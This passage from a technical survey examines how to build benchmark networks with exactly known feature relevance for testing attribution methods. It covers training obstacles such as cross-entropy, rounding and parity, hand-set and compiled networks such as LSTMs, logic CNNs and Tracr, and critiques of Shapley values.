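Other researchers define relevance by what the network uses, as the network reference does. *OpenXAI* (2022), which presents a toolkit for testing scoring methods, says that scores should explain the model and not the data behind it. Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise ask for scores to reflect the inputs that influence the output. By this standard x2 is relevant, because changing it from −1 to 1 while x1 stays at 0 changes the exact predictor's output from 1 to −1.

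No scoring method can satisfy both the statistical association property and the requirement from Sundararajan and colleagues on this task. Sundararajan and colleagues require a feature to have a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The valid inputs (0, −1) and (0, 1) differ only in x2, so x2 needs a non-zero score when one of them is the baseline for the other, but the statistical association property requires its score to be zero.

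Haufe and colleagues question whether it makes sense to say that a network "uses" a suppressor. If the disturbance s changes in the real world, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone alters x2 in the network's input and leaves x1 alone. The two sides are therefore considering different interventions. Someone predicting how the network will respond to an altered input needs to know that it subtracts x2, but a high score for x2 does not help someone learn what affects the disease or what distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones.

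If the statistical association property is read literally, neither input of an XOR can have a non-zero score when the two inputs are independent and equally likely to be true or false. Neither input alone is associated with the XOR, although together they determine it. The same is true of the two XOR inputs in the smallest original ANDOR tables. *XAI-TRIS*, which comes from the same research group, instead defines importance by how the data were generated. Such a definition could count both XOR inputs as relevant and still exclude a suppressor, because a suppressor does not help produce the label.

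The irrelevant inputs in the ANDOR tables avoid this dispute as long as the network does not respond to them. An input such as b1 has no association with the label, alone or in combination with other inputs, so a correct network can predict the label without it, and both sides can accept that its score should be zero. If the network has a leak, b1 influences the output despite having no association with the label, and the two sides disagree again.

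## Why training stops short of zero error

Training rarely guarantees that a network ignores irrelevant inputs such as b1. Schwenke and Atzmueller say only that networks with zero error are very hard to create. The difficulty comes from the loss function, computer arithmetic, the task and the training data, but only some of these reasons cause leaks.

### Cross-entropy has no minimum to reach

The cross-entropy ln(1 + e^(−m)) is positive at every finite margin m and always falls as m grows, so no set of weights can minimise it.

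*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses how gradient descent behaves in this situation. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The paper's network is the simplest possible, a single weighted sum of the inputs, and its data are linearly separable, which means that some weighted sum classifies every example correctly. Adding a small positive multiple of that sum's weights to the current weights raises every margin and so lowers the loss. The loss therefore has a downward slope at any finite weights, and training never reaches a resting point. The weights grow without limit while the loss approaches zero.

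The proportions between the weights do settle down. They approach those of the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the nearest examples as far from the threshold as possible for weights of a given overall size. After t steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term swamps the remainder only as fast as ln t grows, which is very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the final proportions usually falls in proportion to 1/ln t. To halve that distance, training has to square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

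These results apply to plain gradient descent on a linear model. Soudry and colleagues stress that other training algorithms, such as Adam, lead to different solutions. Part of the results extends to a large class of deeper networks, those in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li that the margins of these networks also keep growing relative to the size of the weights after every training example is classified correctly.

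The 2025 ANDOR paper does not name its training loss and refers readers to the published code for such details. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, so this obstacle probably applied to its networks.

### One missing row can leave a permanent leak

The remainder ρ(t) matters for irrelevant inputs. Consider the OR task with its three inputs and a linear network

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

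which can make all eight decisions correctly, for instance as x1 + x2 + 1. Suppose that an evaluator holds out the row (1, −1, −1) for testing and trains on the other seven with cross-entropy. The maximum-margin solution for those seven rows is still x1 + x2 + 1, in which x3 has no weight. One might expect the leak to disappear with enough training, but it does not.

Each training row pushes w3 up or down, and the push weakens as the row's margin grows. Most rows have a partner that differs only in x3. When w3 is zero, the two partners push equally hard in opposite directions. The row (1, −1, 1) has lost its partner, so nothing cancels its upward push. As w3 rises, the pairs (−1, 1, ±1) and (−1, −1, ±1) begin to push back. Late in training, these forces balance when

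$$1 - 2\tanh(w_3) = 0$$

which gives w3 = ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. Changing x3 from −1 to 1 then moves the output by ln 3, or about 1.10, however long training continues. The other weights keep growing, so the network eventually gets all eight rows right, including the one it never saw.

The next table gives approximate values late in training. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

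| Training time | Total loss on the seven rows | Smallest training margin | Leak | Leak as a share of that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 6.9 | 1.10 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 13.8 | 1.10 | 8% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000003 | 20.7 | 1.10 | 5% |

The loss falls by a factor of a million between the first line and the last, but the leak stays the same size and its share of the margin falls only from 16% to 5%.

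When the network is trained on the complete table, by contrast, every row has its partner, and every push on w3 is towards zero. In this example w3 shrinks in proportion to 1/t³, so the leak vanishes much faster than the loss.

Even a complete table is not enough if some rows count more than others. Schwenke and Atzmueller always balanced the classes in their training data by copying rows, even when they trained on every row. In the OR task, six rows have the label 1 and two have the label −1, so balancing requires four extra copies of the negative rows. If one negative row appears four times and the other twice, the leak settles at about 0.23 instead of zero. The leak would disappear with two extra copies of each negative row, or with no copying at all.

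The ANDOR networks are not linear and have many more weights, so these figures do not apply to them. But a random split almost always separates some rows from their partners, and the same imbalance could produce leaks in the ANDOR networks. The example also shows that a model can score perfectly on held-out rows and still have a leak that more training will not remove.

### Rounding ends training early

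The rounding that makes standard 32-bit software report a loss of exactly zero above a margin of about 16.6 also affects training. For a network with one output per class, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's output is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. At a margin of 17, p should be about 0.99999996, but the computer rounds it to 1 and the slope becomes zero. The slope for the wrong class is about 0.00000004, which the computer can still represent because it is not added to 1. That example can therefore still change the weights leading to the wrong class, but not those leading to the correct class.

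In the linear example with the missing row, margins reach this level at a training time of about 17 million, when the leak is still 1.10. Plain gradient descent would stop even sooner. After t steps, each further step adds about 1/t to the weight of x1. By roughly two million steps, the weight is about 14, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart, and the additions are too small to change it. Adam rescales its steps by the size of recent slopes, so this second limit does not apply to it in the same way.

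Prieto and colleagues showed that such rounding can determine whether a network learns a general rule. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to zero at 113. In the main experiments, the networks trained on 40% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. On tasks like this, networks often memorise the training pairs first and start to get new pairs right only much later, a delayed improvement called grokking. Without a penalty on large weights, grokking may never happen.

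Throughout training, Prieto and colleagues counted the examples for which the sum inside the loss had rounded to its largest term. Improvement on new pairs stopped when these cases began to appear. It stopped earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and on small training sets it stopped before the network had made any progress on new pairs. To check that the vanishing slope was responsible, they deliberately set the correct class's slope to zero, which ended the improvement in much the same way.

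StableMax, the first of two remedies, replaces the exponential function in the loss with one that grows only linearly for positive outputs. Networks trained this way learned to handle new examples without any penalty on their weights. The part of each training step that points along the current weights mostly enlarges the outputs, so the second remedy removes it. With this change to plain gradient descent, a network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

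Neither remedy makes zero loss attainable. With two outputs z and −z, the StableMax loss is ln(1 + 1/(1 + z)²), which is positive for every finite z. It avoids the rounding problem because it falls slowly. Reaching a loss of 0.000001 takes a z of about 1,000, compared with about 7 for ordinary cross-entropy. The experiments measured decisions, not leaks, so they show that rounding can stop useful learning but not how large the leaks are when learning stops.

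### Penalties on the weights move the optimum

Developers often regularise a network by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. The most common penalty, weight decay, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay gives cross-entropy a minimum at finite weights and keeps margins away from the rounding limit. Prieto and colleagues call it the most reliable way to bring about grokking and attribute its success largely to these effects.

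With the penalty, the exact solution no longer minimizes the total loss. Suppose that training can adjust only the scale k of a network's output k·OR(x1, x2), and that the penalty is 0.01·k². With squared error, the total loss is (k − 1)² + 0.01k², which is smallest at k = 1/1.01, or about 0.990. The outputs are slightly too small, and the squared error is about 0.0001. With cross-entropy, the optimum is at k ≈ 2.8, where the cross-entropy is about 0.058. If someone set k to exactly 1 by hand and resumed training, k would move away from 1 under either loss.

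Outputs that are uniformly too small do little harm to a test of relevance scores, because x3 still has no influence. Weight decay also shrinks w3, and on the complete OR table the optimum has w3 = 0. But weight decay cannot hold w3 at zero when the data are unbalanced, because the slope of w3² is zero at that point and even the slightest gradient from a row without a partner moves the weight. A penalty on |w3| has a constant slope and can cancel a weak gradient, although it also shifts the weights that the network needs. In a related result, Soudry and colleagues note that the optimum approaches a maximum-margin solution as the penalty approaches zero, but generally does not with a penalty of any fixed size.

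Another kind of penalty works better on some tasks. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks to balance accuracy against complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to write the network down. Deleting a connection saves bits, and a simple weight such as 1 takes fewer bits than 0.8372. This penalty therefore favors exact and sparse solutions in a way that weight decay does not.

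Lan and colleagues trained networks on tasks that included addition and several formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Recognising it requires counting, and a network that counts only approximately will fail on long strings. The trained networks often reached 100% accuracy and were small enough for the researchers to understand how they worked. The researchers could then prove that the accuracy holds for every possible input sequence, which no finite test could establish.

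This is probably the closest any training procedure in this literature has come to exact learning. However, its guarantee concerns accuracy, and a perfectly accurate network can still leak, although leaks are easy to check for in a network that someone can read in full. The number of bits also changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient descent has no slope to follow. An evaluator who wants to test scoring methods on typical networks may object that networks selected for simplicity are not typical.

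### Parity and other sensitive functions

Some functions are hard to learn through training even when the network could represent them exactly. The classic example is parity, which is true when the number of true inputs is odd. With two inputs, parity is the same as XOR.

Gradient descent gets almost no signal from parity at the start of training. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be true or false, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the answer. Training begins with small random weights, and at first each weight changes according to how well the units' activity matches the labels. For a unit that computes e^(0.1·s), where s is the sum of k inputs coded as −1 and 1, the average of its activity multiplied by the parity label is sinh(0.1)^k in size. This is about 0.01 for two inputs, 10^(−8) for eight and 10^(−20) for twenty.

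On a complete table, this signal is tiny but free of sampling noise. On a random sample of 1,000 rows, chance correlations between the label and unrelated combinations of inputs are typically around 0.03, far above the signal for eight inputs. The easiest way to lower the training loss is then to use these correlations, which can include irrelevant inputs. Training can still succeed when only a few of the inputs affect the label. Prieto and colleagues used such a task, with 1,000 rows for training and 1,000 for testing, and networks trained with StableMax learned it.

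Researchers describe parity as a highly sensitive function. Sensitivity here is the number of inputs that would each reverse the answer if changed alone, averaged over all rows. For parity, it equals the number of inputs, since changing any one of them reverses the answer. The smallest of the original ANDOR tasks have six relevant inputs each. With AND as the top gate, their sensitivity is only 0.875, because the label is false in most rows and usually stays false when one input changes. With XOR as the top gate, it is 3.125.

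*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that transformers have difficulty with highly sensitive functions. The paper starts from the observation that transformers struggle to learn parity, although they can represent it and older recurrent networks learn it with less difficulty, but easily learn a function that depends only on the first symbol of a string. Earlier limits on how much one symbol can influence the output explained the difficulty with parity but wrongly implied that the first-symbol function should also be hard.

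Hahn and Rofin attribute this to the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the weights. Transformers that compute a highly sensitive function exist, but they are isolated, and the loss rises steeply around them. When inputs are long enough, a tiny change to the weights usually makes such a transformer compute a much less sensitive function.

As a simplified case, suppose an attention layer averages n inputs, each −1 or 1. Changing one input moves the average by 2/n, which is 0.25 for eight inputs and 0.002 for a thousand. To compute parity from this average, the later layers must reverse the output each time the average moves by 2/n. They therefore have to magnify differences in the average about n times, and they magnify errors just as much. With a thousand inputs, an error of 0.002 in the average is enough to reverse the answer.

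Gradient descent also has trouble settling into a minimum with steep surroundings. If the loss near its minimum is ½·h·w², a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. When h is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots and ends further from the minimum. A developer can choose a smaller step, but this slows training everywhere else. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes later work by Vasudeva and colleagues, which found that lower sensitivity also went with flatter minima in functions with non-binary inputs or outputs. The paper also cites evidence from Chiang and Cholak that small design details, such as how a network rescales its internal values, can strongly affect whether it learns sensitive functions.

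The ANDOR tables have at most twelve inputs, so a theorem about long inputs has little direct bearing on them. About three quarters of the original networks reached perfect accuracy, so sensitivity did not always prevent it at this size. Other researchers could use the published code to check whether the remaining quarter were mostly trained on the tasks with XOR. For larger tasks, the evaluator can choose between simple functions that networks can learn almost exactly and sensitive ones that would be a harder test of scoring methods.

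### What it costs to check every input

Even if training produced a network with zero error, someone would have to confirm it. For a small table this is easy, but each additional binary input doubles the number of rows. The table below assumes a computer that evaluates a million rows per second:

| Binary inputs | Rows | Time for a complete check |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
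| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |

The first line matches the size of the largest ANDOR tables. There are about 10^236 possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel either black or white. Most look like random noise and have no correct label, so the list of valid inputs for photographs and texts is not well defined.

Checking a random sample of rows takes less computation than checking every row, but it cannot rule out errors. If a network makes no mistakes on N randomly chosen rows, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. A million flawless rows are therefore still consistent with an error rate of up to about three in a million, which on a task with 40 binary inputs is more than three million wrong rows. The same bound applies to a search for leaks above a chosen size. A sample can show that such leaks are rare,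 but only a complete check or a proof can show that there are none.

When a table is complete, a network can be trained on all of its rows or only some of them, and Schwenke and Atzmueller did both. Holding out rows provides a real test, because a network that handles unseen rows correctly is unlikely to have merely stored the table. But training then puts no direct constraint on the held-out rows, and holding them out usually leaves some rows without partners, which caused a permanent leak in the linear example.

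Training on every row of the table avoids both problems but leaves no rows for testing. The evaluator can still verify every output, since the table contains all the valid inputs, but doesn't know whether the network follows a rule or has stored the answers. This difference could matter for methods that use more than the outputs at valid inputs.

A compromise is to keep rows that differ only in irrelevant inputs together and hold them out as a group, so that the irrelevant inputs remain balanced in the training data. This fails in the OR task, because a network that never sees x1 = 1 with x2 = −1 can fit the other rows by returning x2. But the smallest of the original ANDOR tables has 64 settings of its relevant inputs, each with four versions of b1 and b2. Holding out six settings would leave 58 for training and still test whether the network had done more than memorize rows. If the copies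 used to balance the classes are also made in complete groups, this would remove one likely source of leaks while taking few rows out of training.

### How close training can get

Some of the obstacles weaken if training continues long after the last wrong decision. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse in image classifiers trained this way. In the last layer before the output, the internal values of all the training examples in a class draw together until the gaps between them are tiny compared with the distance between classes. Two ANDOR rows that differ only in b1 belong to the same class, so their internal values would also draw together and b1's share of the output would shrink. But training never completes this collapse, and the pattern concerns examples in the training set. The gaps are also measured relative to the distance between classes, so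 if that distance keeps growing, a leak can become a smaller share of the output without becoming smaller itself, as in the linear example.

Squared error avoids several of the obstacles. Soudry and colleagues point out that it has minima at finite weights. It penalizes outputs that are too large as much as outputs that are too small, so the outputs do not grow without limit. Suppose training has reached network A, whose output is OR(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3, and continues with squared error on the complete table. The average loss is the square of x3's weight, and each step of size 0.1 multiplies that weight by 0.8. After 73 steps, the weight is below 0.00000003.

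At this point, rounding helps the evaluator, unlike with cross-entropy. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a small number to 1 or −1, or subtracting it, leaves the value unchanged. So the computed outputs equal the labels in all eight rows, and the squared error and the leak at valid inputs are both exactly zero.

Real training is less tidy than this example, which assumes that the OR part is already exact. In a network with several layers, some combinations of weights affect the loss only slightly and take far longer to settle, and training may stop at weights other than the best available. A complete table is again important. Soudry and colleagues note that when many solutions fit the data equally well, a linear model trained with squared error from zero weights ends at the one with the smallest weights. Suppose such a model has one weight for every possible product of the three inputs,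 including a constant, so that it can fit any labels for the eight rows. If (1, −1, −1) is missing from training, the model fits the other seven rows exactly but outputs 0 for the missing one. Its partner (1, −1, 1) gets the correct output of 1, so the leak between them is 1.

Networks trained with squared error also learn general rules only some of the time. Prieto and colleagues report that other researchers had observed grokking in shallow networks trained with squared error and no penalty on the weights. In the same settings, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize to new examples. This is a serious drawback for an evaluator who holds out rows, but much less of one for an evaluator who trains on the whole table.

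For tables of the ANDOR size, the most promising approach is therefore to train with squared error on equal numbers of every row, with no penalty on the weights at the end of training, and then check the whole table. No experiment described here has tried this combination and then measured the leaks. Even if it succeeded, only the outputs at valid inputs would be sure to be correct. In the example with network A, the plain gradient for x3 would still be its leftover weight, which is tiny but not zero.

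## Networks built to be exact

An evaluator can obtain an exact network without training one, but training is still the usual choice, even for synthetic tests. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) trains a network on images of circular and square frames, and concedes that the scores will always differ somewhat from the reference because the network only approximates the known function. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) assumes from test accuracies of around 99% that its networks rely on geometric shapes and not on the busy backgrounds. Other researchers write the weights by hand, or cut connections in a trained network, so they know what the network does before they score anything.

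### LSTMs with hand-set weights

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set every weight of four small LSTMs. An LSTM is an older network design for text that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory from each symbol to the next. The tasks came from formal languages. In the counting task, the network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's, ignoring other letters. In another task, it decides whether certain letters occur in a certain order, possibly with other letters in between. In the last, it reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next.

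An LSTM updates its memory c at each symbol t by the rule

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

The gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the gate i sets how much of the new information g is added. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. To count, a designer keeps both gates at 1 and chooses weights that make g a fixed positive number for an a, its negative for a b, and 0 for any other letter. The memory is then positive exactly when the a's outnumber the b's.

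An LSTM gate computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which never quite reaches 1. At z = 5 the gate is about 0.993, so a hundred irrelevant letters in a row would shrink the memory by about half. Once z exceeds about 17, the gate rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the memory stops shrinking. An exact LSTM therefore needs saturated units, which are so close to their limits that small changes in the input barely affect them.

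Hao tested five scoring methods on these networks: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which blanks out one symbol and records the change in output. Although the networks solved their tasks perfectly, only the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients fully matched the expected explanations on any task, and they did so only on the counting task.

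Counting probably suits those two methods because the memory is a plain sum, so each letter's slope reflects its contribution. The other tasks require the network to remember whether something has happened. Suppose a unit computes tanh(10n), where n is the number of a's so far. The first a takes the unit from 0 to 0.999999996, but the slope at that point is only about 0.00000008. Methods that use the slope at the actual input therefore give the letter almost no score, although it alone switched the unit on. If the string has two a's, blanking out either one leaves the unit on, so occlusion scores both at 0. Integrated Gradients can recover the change because it adds up the steep part of the curve, but along its path every letter is partly present at once, which never happens in a real string. A common version of layer-wise relevance propagation for LSTMs passes no relevance through the gates,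 so a symbol that only opens or closes a gate gets no relevance.

Part of the failure also depends on what the evaluator expects. If the task is to find an a followed by a b, either a in the string "aab" could count as decisive. Researchers disagree about such cases even when they know the function exactly.

### Image classifiers made of logic

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a convolutional network that needs no smooth gates. Its units add up their inputs and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives exact logic:

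| Operation | What the unit computes before clipping |
|---|---|
| A AND B | A + B − 1 |
| A OR B | A + B |
| NOT A | 1 − A |

The first layers detect small pixel patterns and combine them into five "concepts". The later layers assign a class based on which concepts appear at which positions. One class, for example, requires a concept at exactly one of two positions, which is an XOR. Unlike in an ordinary classifier, an output unit can equal exactly 1, so cross-entropy can reach zero. Brandt and colleagues report a loss of 0.0000 for all five versions of the network.

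For their reference, they traced influence backwards through the known logic. An AND passes its full influence to both inputs, and an OR divides it among the active ones. They then compared 14 scoring methods with this reference, using graded versions of precision (how much of the relevance lands on pixels that really contribute) and recall (how well the scores reproduce the contributions of those pixels). The table separates pixels that raise the correct class's score from pixels that lower it:

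| Method | Precision, raising | Recall, raising | Precision, lowering | Recall, lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Occlusion | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

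Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Both find the helpful pixels fairly well but wrongly mark many others as harmful. Grad-CAM has a precision of 1.00 on the harmful pixels only because it gives no negative scores and so cannot misplace any.

The top two methods lead partly because the reference scores are computed in a similar way. At the pixel level, Brandt and colleagues multiply each detector weight by the pixel's value, which is close to multiplying the gradient by the input. They also note that Integrated Gradients, which starts from a black image, suits classes that require a concept to be present but not classes that require it to be absent. One class requires four positions to lack a concept, and none of the methods fully identified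 this absence as the reason for the prediction.

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues also set weights by hand. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 weights. It receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and names the most common patch colour. To recognise a colour it checks each of the red, green and blue values for an exact match. For whole numbers, the expression

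$$\max(0,\ x-i) - \max(0,\ x-i-1)$$

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so subtracting the result for i = 127 from the result for i = 126 picks out the value 127 alone. The network then counts the matching pixels. Each patch pixel changes a count by one, so all of them are equally relevant, and the background pixels are irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues let a method pass if its F1 score against this reference was at least 0.5. Several results turned on settings that users often leave at their defaults:

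- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0).
- LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, passed with segments from one algorithm and failed with segments from another.
- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, passed only if the evaluator ignored the signs. It often gave neighbouring pixels of one colour opposite signs.
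- Grad-CAM passed on positive contributions, against a blurred reference that allowed for its coarse heatmaps.

The failure with a black baseline can be defended in the same way as the scores for network C, because blacking out a background pixel can produce an input that never occurs in the task, and the network may respond to it.

Zhang and colleagues made this effect adjustable. They added channels that do nothing on valid images but send arbitrary signals to the counters when an unknown colour appears, imitating a trained network's response to unfamiliar data. With these channels, the popular tests that alter pixels and measure the output become less accurate. One such test inserts pixels in order of their scores. Its ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking without the extra channels and 0.02 with them. For the reverse test, which deletes pixels, the correlation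 fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

### Cutting the connections of a trained network

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, kept the weights of trained networks and guaranteed only that certain image regions are irrelevant to a given output. Their setting, DiFull, arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid. The network processes each photograph separately and has a separate classification output for each, so neither the output for the top-left photograph nor any internal step leading to it can depend on the other three. The network may still misclassify photographs, but its mistakes do not change which regions could have affected each output.

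The bottom-right photograph deliberately shows the same class as the top-left one, so a method that highlights anything resembling the class will mark both, although only one can influence the score. Rao and colleagues ran 2,000 such tests per method on two image-recognition networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion also did well, but Grad-CAM marked both photographs.

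Grad-CAM can give a positive score to something that has no effect on the output. Suppose one map of the layer's activity has two positions, one in each photograph, and both have a value of 1. The output rises with the first at a slope of 1 and does not depend on the second. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over the whole map, which gives 0.5, and multiplies the activity at each position by that average, so both positions score 0.5. Multiplying each position's activity by its own slope would have given 1 and 0.

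RISE, which covers random parts of the image, also did poorly. It scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. For a pixel with no influence, this is the average output over all masks, which is usually above zero. With 1,000 masks, chance adds further differences between scores, and pixels that happen to be visible in the same masks as relevant ones are credited with some of their effect.

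DiFull does not show how a method should divide the relevance within the top-left photograph, where the reference is unknown. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not typically have fully separate outputs, so they also tried a version that cuts fewer connections. The results were very similar.

### Programs compiled into transformers

The hand-set networks described so far are LSTMs and convolutional networks, and Zhang and colleagues list transformers among the designs their study leaves out. Half of the configurations in the ANDOR experiments were transformers. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, can fill this gap by translating programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. RASP's operations match the parts of a transformer. Choosing which positions to read from becomes attention, and arithmetic at a single position becomes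 a feed-forward layer. For example, a program that computes the share of x's among the symbols read so far marks each x with 1 and every other symbol with 0, then uses attention to average the marks.

In that program, swapping a y for a z cannot change the output, because both are marked 0. But the compiled network still stores which symbol it read, so some of its internal values change. The network therefore has no leak for this swap but has an internal response, which makes it a harder test for methods that use the network's internals.

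Compiled transformers are much sparser and tidier than trained ones. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to follow known programs. During training, they copied internal values from one input's run into another's and penalised the network if its output differed from what the program would produce after the same swap. They also penalised it when parts with no role in the program affected the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network, but because a training loss enforces the match, the influence of those parts is small but not necessarily zero.

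Researchers designed both tools mainly to test mechanistic interpretability methods. The programs also determine which inputs matter, so an evaluator could use the same networks to test relevance scores.

A recent pipeline compiles rules instead of programs. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, trained a network to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, imitated it with a decision tree, and turned the tree's 14 rules into a second network whose logic is fixed. The original network was 94% accurate. The compiled one was 89% accurate, or 92% after they reduced it to four rules. On a diabetes dataset, eight rules gave 73% accuracy. The compiled network misclassifies some patients but follows its rules exactly, so a measurement that appears in no rule has no influence on its output. Gradient methods would work poorly here because the rules compare measurements with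 thresholds. Each comparison returns only 0 or 1, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

### Functions that are exact by definition

A logical formula is not approximated by weights, and a computer can calculate its exact Shapley values from the truth table. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even these exact values are misleading. They define an explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of inputs that determines it, as in the ANDOR experiments, and consider an input irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no such set.

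One of their examples is the function

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)\ \text{ OR }\ (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. When x1 is 1, the function returns x2, and when x1 is 0, it returns x3. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only explanation is that x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The third input is irrelevant here. If all eight rows are equally common, the Shapley values are −0.25, −0.375 and 0.125. The irrelevant x3 gets a score because its value raises the expected output as long as x1 is still hidden.

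*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, there is a Boolean function and a row for which an irrelevant input gets the largest score in absolute terms. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if its power is on and at least one of three safety checks fails. In the row where the power is on and all three checks pass, the passed checks guarantee that the alarm is silent whether or not the power is on, so the power is irrelevant by this definition. Its Shapley value is 17/64, or about 0.27, while each check gets −15/64, or about −0.23.

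The case is less damaging than the ranking alone suggests, because the scores also have signs. The power's score is positive, which is correct because having power makes an alarm more likely on average. The three checks have negative scores, so a reader looking for the inputs that support the silence would find them. The example misleads a reader who ignores the signs and takes the largest number as the main reason.

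These inputs also differ from the irrelevant inputs in the ANDOR tasks. The alarm's power matters in other rows, whereas b1 never affects the label, and its exact Shapley value is 0. The objection therefore concerns the ranking of inputs that the function uses somewhere, and does not explain why KernelSHAP gave b1 nonzero scores. A comparison by Huang and Marques-Silva may help explain those scores. They found that values from the SHAP software essentially never matched exact calculations, and that even the order of the inputs rarely matched.

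Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion about both LIME and Shapley values. They hold that a sound method should give no importance to an input that neither influences the output nor depends statistically on inputs that do. According to their analysis, both methods break this rule even when the computation is exact and the inputs are independent. With independent inputs, an input that never affects the output has a Shapley value of zero, so the failure must involve inputs that have no effect near one prediction but affect the output elsewhere.

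The three-input function above shows how this happens to LIME. Here LIME fits a weighted sum, and rows that resemble the explained one count for more in the fit. If every changed input halves a row's weight, the fit at (1, 0, 1) has coefficients of −1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Ignoring sign, the idle x3 has the same size of coefficient as x1, which decides which of the other two inputs the function reads. Giving less weight to rows that differ more from the explained one would reduce the coefficient of x3, but it reaches zero only when the rows with x1 = 0 have no weight.

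Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the input space into regions where the same variables matter, and scoring the variables within each region. Dividing this table by the value of x1 would give x3 the desired score of 0 at (1, 0, 1). But x1 would then be constant within each region, so a method that measures the effect of variation within the region would also give x1 a score of 0, even though x1 is part of the only explanation of the prediction.

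### Averaging out a leak

An evaluator can also start from a trained network and remove its leak exactly. Network A, with the output OR(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3, leaks through x3. Take two copies of it, replace x3 with the constant 1 in one copy and −1 in the other, and average their outputs:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f_A(x_1, x_2, 1) + f_A(x_1, x_2, -1)\bigr] = \mathrm{OR}(x_1, x_2)$$

The input x3 is no longer connected to anything, so the leak is gone at valid inputs, between them and inside the network. The same construction repairs network C, where x3 affected the output only between its valid values. Its average is the plain formula for OR, and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0 instead of 0.65, 0.25 and −0.40.

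The number of copies doubles with each irrelevant two-valued input, so k such inputs need 2^k copies. The smallest of the original ANDOR tasks would need four copies, and the version with three irrelevant inputs would need eight. The version with two four-valued irrelevant inputs would need 16. With 30 irrelevant two-valued inputs, the average would take about a billion copies.

A single copy with x3 fixed at 1 would also remove the leak completely. For network A, that copy would output 1.3 and −0.7, which have the correct sign but are each off by 0.3. Unlike fixing x3, averaging never increases the mean squared error, because it removes the error that comes from the leak and leaves the error that the two rows share. A network with the output 0.7·OR(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3 would therefore become 0.7·OR(x1, x2), which is still not exact.

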